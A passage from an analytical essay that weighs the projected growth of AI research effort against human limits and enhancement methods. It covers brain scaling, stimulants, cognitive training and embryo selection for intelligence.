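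This growth will be hard to sustain. The world's population grows by only about 1 per cent a year, and that rate is falling, so most of the increase has to come from a rising share of people going into research. The ablest candidates tend to enter first, so later recruits lower the average. Each researcher also contributes about a twentieth as much to the rate of progress as before, because the number of researchers rose twentyfold while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

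New researchers also have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge", and found in patent records that American inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, specialising more and relying more on teams. Longer training leaves fewer years for research. The number of researchers is therefore a poor measure of each one's ability, and its growth probably overstates the growth in what they can achieve.

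### Is AI research effort growing 500 times faster?

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the growth of AI by measuring both in *research effort*. This is the total thinking work that goes into research, counted as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. Models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power for running them grows about 2.5-fold. If companies used both gains to run more copies of a model, without making it more capable, the two rates would multiply and the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year.

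The tenfold figure is based largely on prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for text), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Competition accounts for part of such falls, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that doubling effective compute in training roughly halves the cost of running a model. But a footnote in their paper derives a rule by which halving the running cost takes four times the effective compute. Under that rule, ten times the compute makes models only 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the number of copies grows about eightfold a year rather than 25-fold.

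On the other hand, the 25-fold figure leaves out improvements in the models themselves, which could make AI research effort grow faster. It is a rough central estimate that could be much too high or much too low.

From these rates, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI's thinking work is growing "more than 500x faster" than that of humans. Growing 25-fold means growing by 2,400 per cent, and they divide this by the human 4 per cent:

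2,400% / 4% = 600

The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio depends on measuring growth over a year. Over a month, the same two trends give growth of 30.8 per cent and 0.33 per cent, a ratio of 94. Over a decade, the ratio is about 200 trillion. The ratio rises with the length of the period because compounding adds far more to the faster trend.

Logarithms remove the problem, because the logarithm of a growth factor increases in direct proportion to time:

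ln 25 / ln 1.04 = 3.219 / 0.0392 ≈ 82

This ratio is the same for any unit of time. AI research effort doubles about every 2.6 months and human research effort about every 17.7 years, so AI effort doubles 82 times in the time human effort takes to double once. With the eightfold estimate, the ratio would be 53. "About 80 times faster" is a fairer summary than "more than 500".

The choice matters most when MacAskill and Moorhouse test how robust their conclusion is. They argue that even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. If that means dividing the annual growth rate of 2,400 per cent by 100, AI research effort would grow by 24 per cent a year. But if it means that each doubling takes a hundred times as long, AI research effort would grow by only 3.3 per cent a year, which is slower than the human rate.

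| Research effort | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiplied after ten years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 17.7 years | 1.5 |
| AI, each doubling taking 100 times as long | 3.3% | 21.5 years | 1.4 |
| AI, percentage growth divided by 100 | 24% | 3.2 years | 8.6 |
| AI, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 10 million |
| AI, current trend | 25-fold | 2.6 months | 95 trillion |

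The 24 per cent case supports their claim. If AI and human research effort started equal, their total would grow about fivefold in ten years, compared with 1.5-fold for humans alone. In the 3.3 per cent case the claim fails, because the total would grow slightly more slowly than human effort does now. But a slowdown that severe would be extraordinary. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort still increases fivefold a year even though training runs stop growing.

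The bottom row is an extrapolation that soon loses any clear meaning, although their aggressive scenario assumes 25-fold growth a year for a decade. If AI matched the world's human researchers today, who number about ten million, and then grew 95-trillion-fold, it would be doing the work of more than 100 billion researchers for every person alive.

Growth rates also leave out the starting point. If AI research effort were now only 1 per cent of the human total, it would catch up in about 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, but would need 26 years at 24 per cent a year.

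### Can copies of an AI system stand in for researchers?

All these figures depend on the assumption that twice as many copies do the work of twice as many researchers, which is the weakest step in the comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this assumption reasonable but accept that there is room for disagreement.

The first difficulty is that copies of a model share its weaknesses. The models that failed to design a useful test for METR might not have succeeded with a million more attempts. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. They use the game to argue that their estimate is too low, since a more capable model can be worth more than many extra copies. But the game also shows that numbers don't always make up for a lack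 of ability. The assumption is safest for work that divides into many separate attempts, with a reliable way to recognise a good one.

Even capable researchers get in each other's way. When more of them work at once, they duplicate more of each other's results. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this and the growing difficulty of research with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

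Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 32-fold. They set β at 2.4, which makes progress harder as technology advances. In this model, to fit a century's worth of progress into ten years, research effort must grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. The ten-millionfold increase in the conservative scenario easily exceeds that, while growth of 24 per cent a year falls far short.

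The result is less certain if some research cannot be done in parallel. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because extra researchers eventually spend most of their time waiting for experiments. In that model, ten million times the effort speeds up technological progress about 13-fold, before accounting for research becoming harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

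Experiments are the most obvious cause of such waiting. A drug trial takes months or years however many AI copies are available to analyse it, and laboratories need equipment and people. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could raise the overall rate even if medicine did not advance. These are good reasons to expect research to speed up, but they do not show by how much.

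The limit set by human work is easier to calculate. If people still had to do one hour in ten of the work on every research project, perhaps choosing the question or running the equipment, unlimited AI for the other nine hours would let the same number of researchers finish at most ten times as many projects. After that, research would again grow only as fast as the number of people doing it, about 4 per cent a year. For total research to grow 600-fold in a decade while the number of researchers rises 1.5-fold, the human share would have to fall to about one hour in 400.

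## Why can machine intelligence be scaled up more easily than a brain?

A company that wants more thinking from an AI model can buy more computers and run more copies. People can train their brains better or recruit others to help, but an adult's brain stays about the same size, works at about the same speed and serves one person. This accounts for much of the gap between the growth rates of machine intelligence and human cognitive ability.

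### What limits the size and speed of a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is very little for a computer but a lot for an animal. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but accounts for about 20 per cent of its energy use. In newborns the share is 60 per cent. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy increased the risk of starving. Birth also limited brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which walking upright keeps narrow.

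Both limits have loosened, since food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver large-headed babies by caesarean section. But a larger brain would probably raise cognitive ability only modestly. Brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.4. Even if size caused the whole correlation, a person with a brain one standard deviation larger would score only about six IQ points higher (0.4 × 15).

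Larger brains also need more wiring. White matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as the computation itself. A fibre's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate, so doubling the rate quadruples both.

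The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. Signals also have further to go in a bigger brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) explains that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution, but their main rhythms kept similar frequencies. A small number of thick, fast fibres may compensate for the longer distances. If so, large brains have had to use space and energy just to stay as quick as small ones.

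Any change that acts on early development has to wait for a child to grow up. A child born in 2012, the year of AlexNet, is still at school. Each child also has to learn everything from scratch, because no two brains share a memory. People can pass on what they know only through speech, writing or some other action, which others must then take in through their senses.

### Algernon's law

If a simple change made brains much better without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it already. Yudkowsky (1996) stated this as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

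The human brain expanded rapidly in recent evolutionary history, so natural selection has had the chance to keep the large, simple improvements. If a single mutation would greatly raise intelligence but has not spread, it must therefore have side effects that outweigh its benefit to reproduction. Yudkowsky offered the law as a working rule for people who want to enhance brains, and expected them to find ways around it.

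Bostrom and colleagues use the argument to ask why, if a proposed enhancement is so useful, people have not already evolved it. One good answer is that conditions have changed. This answer works for slightly prolonging brain growth in infancy, because the extra food and longer childhood were dangerous for hunter-gatherers but are manageable now. It might also work for a change that improved abstract reasoning but weakened smell or memory for landmarks. Drugs that let people sleep less are more doubtful, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

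Another answer is that evolution could not use metal wires or electric power, and it rarely produces a set of changes that are harmful separately but useful together. Finally, people may want things that natural selection does not favour. A change that made someone a better mathematician but less likely to have children would tend to die out, yet some people might still choose it.

The law is a weaker barrier than it first appears. Many healthy people are far more able than average, so the average brain is not at a ceiling. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that natural selection can remove harmful mutations only up to a point, which leaves room for genetic methods. But the exceptions to the law are mostly one-off gains. Extra calories, for example, help only until skull size or wiring becomes the limit. Evolution can change the brain only through intermediate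 versions that survive and reproduce. Engineers can redesign an AI model without that constraint, and they still have the old model if the new design fails.

### Do people really run at 10 bits a second?

The slowest part of human thinking may be taking in information and acting on it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people do this at about 10 bits a second across a wide range of activities. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

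To calculate the rate, they count only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

How hard the typist strikes the keys does not count, because it doesn't change the text. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) cites a study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

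Slow fingers do not seem to be the cause. In one contest, players inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record-holder needed about 5.5 seconds for the inspection. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second, before the fast hand movements began. Other activities give somewhat different figures:

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
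| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to spoken English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The spread shows that 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate experiment that put people's capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits a second.

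The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the brain discards almost everything it receives, partly because people follow one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give them a great advantage. Nobody knows why thinking works this way. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit.

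Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. The omission matters a lot when comparing people with robots, but less when comparing them with AI that does research or office work. Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

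A more serious problem for this comparison is that the rate is a poor measure of the quality of thought. Copying out a proof scores higher than discovering it, because copying is faster. Jiang adds that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, but the estimate counts only the small amount of new information. The brain may also form plans faster than anyone can express them. The 10-bit estimate is better evidence of how quickly people can learn from each other than of how well they can think.

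This rate also limits how much a person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister put the theoretical capacity of the brain's connections at about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. Extra storage would therefore help people little unless they could also absorb information faster.

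### What more computing power adds to a machine

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence and argue that all of them grow with effective compute:

| Advantage | A person | An AI system | What more compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reads about 240 words a minute | Takes in several books in seconds | Faster reading and writing |
| Processing speed | Follows one line of thought | Can work faster or try many approaches at once | Both, with diminishing returns |
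| Memory | Holds about seven items in mind | Has memorised large parts of the internet | More working memory and faster access to it |
| Moving between computers | Depends on one brain | Can run on any sufficiently powerful computer | Better computers to move to |
| Exact copying | Has to teach a successor | Passes on its code and everything it has learned | More copies running at once |
| Sharing experience | Describes it to others | Sends records and learning updates directly | More copies contributing experience |

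A person reading 240 words a minute takes about five and a half hours to finish an 80,000-word book. But comparisons of raw transmission rates exaggerate how much faster machines are. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence (2026) gives 2,000 bits a minute for a person and 600 billion for a machine, a ratio of 300 million. The human figure includes only the information in language, while the machine figure includes everything a connection can carry. By the measure used for the typist, a model that wrote 60 words a second would produce about 300 bits a second, or 30 times the typist's rate. For a much larger lead in written output, the model would have to run as many copies at once.

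Extra copies of an AI system help only with work that can be done in parallel. When each step depends on the one before, as in a long calculation, only faster chips or better methods save time.

An AI company can copy a trained model onto another computer instead of training a second one, while a university that wants a second expert has to find someone and wait years for them to train. The copy includes whatever the original has stored in memory, and the company can pause it, restart it or restore it from a backup.

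Identical copies of an AI system can also learn from one another. Each copy works on different examples and calculates how its internal settings should change. The system then applies the average of these changes to every copy, so each one learns from all the examples. Genewein and colleagues caution that records of someone else's actions are sometimes not enough for learning to make decisions. Such records may not show what would have happened after a different choice.

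The six advantages depend on compute in different ways. More compute directly increases a machine's speed and working memory. All digital software can be copied exactly and moved between computers, however much compute is available. Extra compute makes these features more valuable by allowing more copies to run. Faster computers also improve people's assisted ability, but not their own reading speed or working memory.

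Copies also lack variety. Xie and Alanwar describe research in which a group of 100 people held between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts of a common noun such as "penguin". Alignment, the training that fits AI models to human preferences, narrows the range of concepts a model uses, and none of the models in another study they cite was as diverse as a human population. A thousand people therefore bring more starting points to a problem than a thousand copies do. Buying more hardware does not add variety, although running several different models could add some.

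### Learning from less, on less power

People learn language from far fewer examples than machines do. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, and a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. The AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that children also learn from what they see. By the age of four, a child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much data as the text in the largest training sets.

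The number of raw bytes probably overstates how much the child learns from them. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing lines within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Learning this narrower range requires only about two bits, since log₂(180/40) ≈ 2. People born blind also learn language, and their judgments of animals' shape, texture and size largely agree with those of sighted people. Vision is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people need so few words.

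A machine has to learn only once for all its copies. If a model trains on ten trillion words and then runs as a million copies, it has used ten million words per copy, fewer than the lowest estimate of how many words a person has encountered by age 20. The need for data holds AI back most where few examples exist, as in a new field of research or a craft that nobody has written down. More compute helps there only if the system can generate useful practice for itself.

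Machines can also learn the wrong lesson from plentiful data. Xie and Alanwar tested programs that control robots. One program followed the instruction in 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction identified the task. In other scenes, the layout had always indicated the task during training. When the researchers changed the instruction in those scenes, that program never carried out the new task, because it had learned to rely on the layout and ignore the words. A second program carried out the new task only 28 per cent of the time. People usually keep using both sources and give more weight to the more reliable one. Neuroscientists quoted in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) say people are also good at learning new things without forgetting old ones.

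The brain is also very energy-efficient. A gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Since the brain accounts for a fifth of the body's energy use, the same power would sustain about ten million people, not counting heating, transport and everything else they need. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation, in which physical quantities vary continuously as they do in neurons, could in principle be more efficient than digital computation.

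The brain is efficient but hard to scale. It cannot draw 40 watts to think twice as much, whereas an AI company can double its power supply if the results are worth the price of the electricity. The brain also uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, blowflies use about 5 × 10^−14 joules for each bit of visual information. That is around 17 million times the physical minimum at body temperature. Computers in 2015 were still much less efficient, but chip designers can keep reducing the energy their hardware needs, while neurons in blowflies and humans stay much the same.

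### Could a narrow channel be an advantage?

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, argues that slow communication helped to make human intelligence what it is. He defines an "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate

Lawrence compares people and computers by dividing computing power by communication rate. For a person, 10^18 operations a second divided by 100 bits a second gives 10^16. For a desktop computer, 10^10 operations a second divided by 10^9 bits a second gives 10. The figure for human computing power is a rough guess at what simulating a brain would require, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap between the two ratios. Lawrence likens people to a car with a Formula One engine and bicycle wheels because they can communicate so little of what they compute.

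Because people can share so little of what they think, each has to build a detailed model of the world and of other people, which words and gestures then only need to update. In one of Lawrence's examples, someone comes home to find their partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting in silence. They go straight to the kitchen to make the partner's favourite hot drink, and the sound of the kettle is enough to show the partner that they know what has happened. On this view, scarce communication forces people to form deep abstractions, and machines that can exchange vast amounts of data may never need to.

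The argument plausibly explains how people came to think as they do, but it does not show that machines cannot acquire the same abstractions another way, such as from human writing, which already contains many of them. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human data gives models at least some ability to reason with human concepts, though they are unsure whether it is enough. They list an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among recent achievements. A system probably could not produce such a proof without handling deep abstractions, even if it remains worse than people at reading a silent partner.

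Abstraction also helps explain why people with similar brains can differ so much in what they achieve. A correlation of 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability means size accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability. Training can greatly improve performance on particular tasks without changing brain size. Memory champions imagine a familiar walk and place the items they want to remember along it. Chess masters see a position as a few meaningful groups of pieces, while beginners have to remember each piece separately.

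Better concepts can greatly extend what a person does at 10 bits a second, most of all in mathematics. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which new definitions build on earlier ones. A definition's full length grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, but the version a mathematician reads stays about the same length. This compression is the best reason to doubt that a fixed brain means fixed ability. But every new mathematician must spend years learning those concepts, while an AI model can learn them once and pass them to all its copies.

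## How much could drugs, training and genetics add, and how soon?

Enhancement aims to change the brain itself, whereas schooling and better concepts help people get more out of the brains they have. Healthy adults already take stimulants and pay for brain training, and couples can buy a test that ranks their embryos by predicted intelligence. But nobody can yet edit enough of a person's DNA to raise intelligence.

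### Stimulants

The prescription drugs modafinil, methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine are popular as "smart drugs". *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy, well-rested adults. Modafinil raised test scores by 0.12 standard deviations (SDs) and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also found small gains from stimulants.

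On an IQ test, 0.12 and 0.21 SDs would equal about two and three points. But the studies measured narrower skills, and methylphenidate helped mainly with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Better attention does not necessarily make someone better at hard problems.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this with a puzzle in which participants had to choose the most valuable combination of items within a weight limit. The number of possible combinations quickly becomes too large to check them all, so finding a good solution requires a systematic approach. Forty adults attempted eight of these puzzles, twice each, in four sessions, one on each drug and one on a placebo.

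The drugs did not significantly change how often participants found the best combination, which was about half the time, but the average value of their answers fell slightly. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They tried harder but less systematically, so each move improved the result by less. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

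This small trial tested single doses on one kind of puzzle, so it does not show how stimulants affect research. The reversal is still discouraging, because researchers probably resemble the stronger performers. A dose also wears off within about a day, so someone who takes the drug for years gets the same small boost each time.

### Brain training

People who practise a mental task get better at it, and often at similar tasks. Psychologists call improvement at similar tasks *near transfer*, as when studying algebra helps with geometry. *Far transfer* is improvement at something only loosely related, as if studying algebra helped with learning Chinese. Training would have to produce far transfer to raise general ability.

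In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) combined 14 meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people and several kinds of training, including memory exercises, video games, music and chess. They found that training improved performance on similar tasks (near transfer). The average gain on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was 0.12 SDs, but it dropped to zero when they corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies with an active control group, which does another engaging activity so that both groups have reason to expect an improvement.

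A newer meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found more favourable results for one type of exercise. It separated "span" training, in which people recall a list after a short delay, from "updating" training, in which they keep revising what they hold in mind as new items arrive. Updating training improved other abilities, such as mathematics and intelligence test scores, by 0.12 SDs (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.19). Span training had almost no effect, though the difference between the two was only marginally significant.

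Fu and colleagues did not require an active control group, and their 0.12 matches Gobet and Sala's uncorrected figure. Some or all of the effect may therefore come from participants' expectations. *Can we enhance working memory?* describes other reasons why meta-analyses of training disagree. For example, some counted success at slight variants of the training task as improved memory. Even the top of Fu and colleagues' interval would be worth only about three IQ points, roughly what one or two extra years at school add.

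### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method already on sale. Parents choose among embryos created by fertilising eggs in a laboratory (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF), and the embryos' DNA is not altered. A couple may have as many as ten embryos. The laboratory takes a few cells from each one and reads their DNA. A company uses the results to calculate a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo the doctor should transfer to the womb.

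The average benefit, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is:

expected gain = expected best of n (in SDs) × SD of the predicted trait among siblings

The "expected best of n" is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal curve. For ten embryos it is 1.54 SDs above the mean. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the gain from a perfect genetic predictor in a paper that MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ has an SD of 7.5 points among siblings:

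1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

Real scores capture only part of the genetic effect. For a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, the calculation has three steps:

1. Across the population, the predicted part of IQ has an SD of 15 × √0.12 ≈ 5.2 points.
2. Siblings have the same parents, so their genetic variance is only about half that of the population. Dividing by √2 gives an SD of about 3.7 points.
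3. The expected gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 3.7 ≈ 5.7 points.

This is still too high if the score partly reflects family circumstances. Parents provide both genes and a home, so a variant that is common in well-off families can predict high test scores without affecting the brain. Such a variant helps predict differences between strangers but is useless for choosing among one couple's embryos, any of which would grow up in the same home.

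Estimates of how much predictive power genetic scores lose when siblings are compared vary widely. The test company RiotIQ, summarising a study of siblings, puts the loss at about half. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only 5 per cent among siblings. Wolfram and colleagues found in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* that a new score for general cognitive ability kept about 88 per cent of its effect within families. The score comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing, but the researchers checked it on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings from two separate studies.

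A 12 per cent loss would reduce the gain from 5.7 points to 5.0, and a loss of half would reduce it to 2.8.

| Number of embryos | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with a score explaining 12% | The same score, if it loses half its effect among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos raises the gain by only about 60 per cent. Embryos also often fail to implant. If the best of ten fails and the couple uses the second best, the expected gain with the 12 per cent score drops from 5.7 points to 3.7.

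An average gain of a few IQ points matters most at the top of the range. If every child gained 5.7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly triple, but all parents would have to use IVF. If one birth in a hundred involved embryo selection, average IQ would rise by 0.06 points. Even if every birth did, one round of selection every 30 years would add 1.9 points a decade, less than the Flynn effect added in the twentieth century.

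### What companies claim and how critics respond

According to the blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares conflicts of interest, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby from polygenic selection in 2021. The company tested only for health risks, as Orchid still does. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics launched a $5,999 service that also covered intelligence. Herasight entered the market soon afterwards. The post reports that it claimed selecting embryos with its predictor would add six to nine IQ points, and that it accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions. By 2026, according to WYSU (2026), Herasight was predicting height, body mass index and longevity as well as IQ, while Nucleus offered a longer list of traits that included left-handedness.

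The lower end of Herasight's claim is plausible. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that its score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study. By the formula, that gives a gain of 6.6 points with ten embryos, or 5.8 if the score keeps 88 per cent of its effect within families. Correcting for the imprecision of a brief test would raise both estimates.

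In September 2026 Nucleus published a new model that uses about seven million genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's estimate of a 14.3-point gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points, though parents could easily mistake the larger figure for the benefit of selection. Nucleus says its model explains 19 per cent of the differences within families, which gives 7.1 points under the formula, so the company's figures are consistent. They come from data on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, not from following children whose parents selected them as embryos.

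That same month the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division concluded the company had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk, and in particular had not shown that it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal, and in December CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* still listed intelligence among the traits the company predicts.

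The advertising body's finding is compatible with a real average gain. If a score explains 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ only about 64 per cent of the time. Selection would improve the odds, but many parents would still choose the embryo that would have had the lower IQ.

Other critics doubt that the benefit is worth having. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* calls the likely benefits minimal and the risks real. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, by Arthur Caplan and James Tabery, dismisses "genetic optimization" as marketing and argues that research has found no major genetic markers for intelligence. That is true but does not refute the method, because polygenic scores add up the effects of thousands of minor markers. The lack of evidence from selected children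 is harder to answer, and will stay that way for years, because children whose parents used the 2025 tests will not turn 18 until about 2044.

Better polygenic scores can increase the gain, up to a limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that using the best score of 2016 to select among ten embryos would have gained about three IQ points. It put the ceiling at about nine points, assuming that common variants explain a third of the variance in intelligence test scores. If Nucleus's figure of 7.2 points is right, the gain has more than doubled in ten years and is already close to that ceiling. Better intelligence tests or data on rare variants could raise the ceiling somewhat.

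### Editing genes and repeating selection in the laboratory

Selection is limited to the gene combinations that the parents produce. *Germline editing* would change the DNA of an embryo, or of a cell that becomes one, so that the child and the child's descendants carry the change. Since each variant has a tiny effect, a large gain would take many edits. If each edit added a quarter of a point (an invented figure), 50 points would take 200 successful edits.

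Gene editing would also require knowing which variants cause differences in ability. A polygenic score can predict ability without this knowledge because parents pass on DNA in long stretches. A variant that doesn't affect ability can still predict it if it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that does. An embryo chosen for the first variant will usually carry the second too, but editing in only the first would not raise ability.

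In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers drugs and brain training too weak and regards germline engineering as the method that will work. The goal is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. A summary table compares the methods numerically, but Benson-Tilsen says the numbers are made up, so the table is not evidence for any of them.

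One proposal is to repeat selection in cell culture. If researchers could trigger meiosis, the cell division that reshuffles a person's chromosomes to make eggs or sperm, in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could pick the cells with the best scores, combine them and start again. Several generations of selection would take months instead of a century. Benson-Tilsen estimates, very roughly, that $100,000 and a few months could yield a cell whose polygenic score is more than ten SDs above average. Selecting the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 SDs.

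To convert this into IQ, the overview multiplies by the correlation between the score and measured ability, which is about one third for a score that explains a little over a tenth of the variance:

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 SDs ≈ 50 IQ points

If the score loses half its effect within families, 50 points becomes 25. The calculation also assumes each extra variant keeps adding the same amount. Nobody has lived with a score ten SDs above average, so no data exist to test this assumption. Animal and plant breeders have taken traits far beyond their original range, which suggests large gains are possible, but they did so over many generations and discarded the failures.

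The main obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that cells grown in a dish do not reliably have the right chemical marks on their DNA. In eggs and sperm, these marks help to control which genes an embryo switches on. Scientists don't fully understand which pattern of marks leads to healthy development, or how to produce it in a given cell. One possible way round the problem is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the correct marks.

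Editing genes in adults would avoid these problems by putting helpful variants directly into their brain cells. But editors are hard to deliver to the brain, they damage DNA, and many cells would not receive the changes. Many of the genes also act during childhood, and editing them later cannot rebuild a developed brain. The overview's optimistic ceiling is around two or three SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This is a guess, because nobody has raised a healthy adult's intelligence in this way.

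It also considers transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, which is only about 0.1 per cent of the number already there. Researchers can't yet grow high-quality neurons for this purpose, and the surgery would be risky.

### Objections and replies

Selection and editing raise very different safety concerns. A couple who select an embryo could have had the same child by chance, so a useless score leaves them with an ordinary child. The score might still favour variants that raise the risk of some illness, though defenders reply that higher scores for cognitive ability mostly correlate with better health. Radar Digital reports that in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said polygenic screening lacked enough evidence of safety and effectiveness for clinics to offer it, and that choosing traits such as intelligence was outside the scope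 of reproductive medicine. Couples who don't otherwise need IVF would also take on its burden and risks.

Germline editing is riskier because a mistake could affect every cell in the child's body and pass to later generations. Benson-Tilsen accepts its many dangers but thinks researchers could reduce them enough to make it worthwhile. Whether they could is hard to judge in advance, since some harms might appear only in adulthood.

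A child cannot consent to selection or editing, but nobody consents to their genes, and parents make many irreversible choices for their children. The overview adds that parents could select for good health and a sound mind as well as intelligence. These arguments support selection more strongly than editing, because editing would expose the child to risks that ordinary conception does not.

D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Ancestry adds to this inequality, because researchers have built the scores mostly from people of European descent. The education score that Merchant describes explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. Falling prices would widen access and more diverse data would improve accuracy, but wealthy Europeans and Americans would still have had a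 head start.

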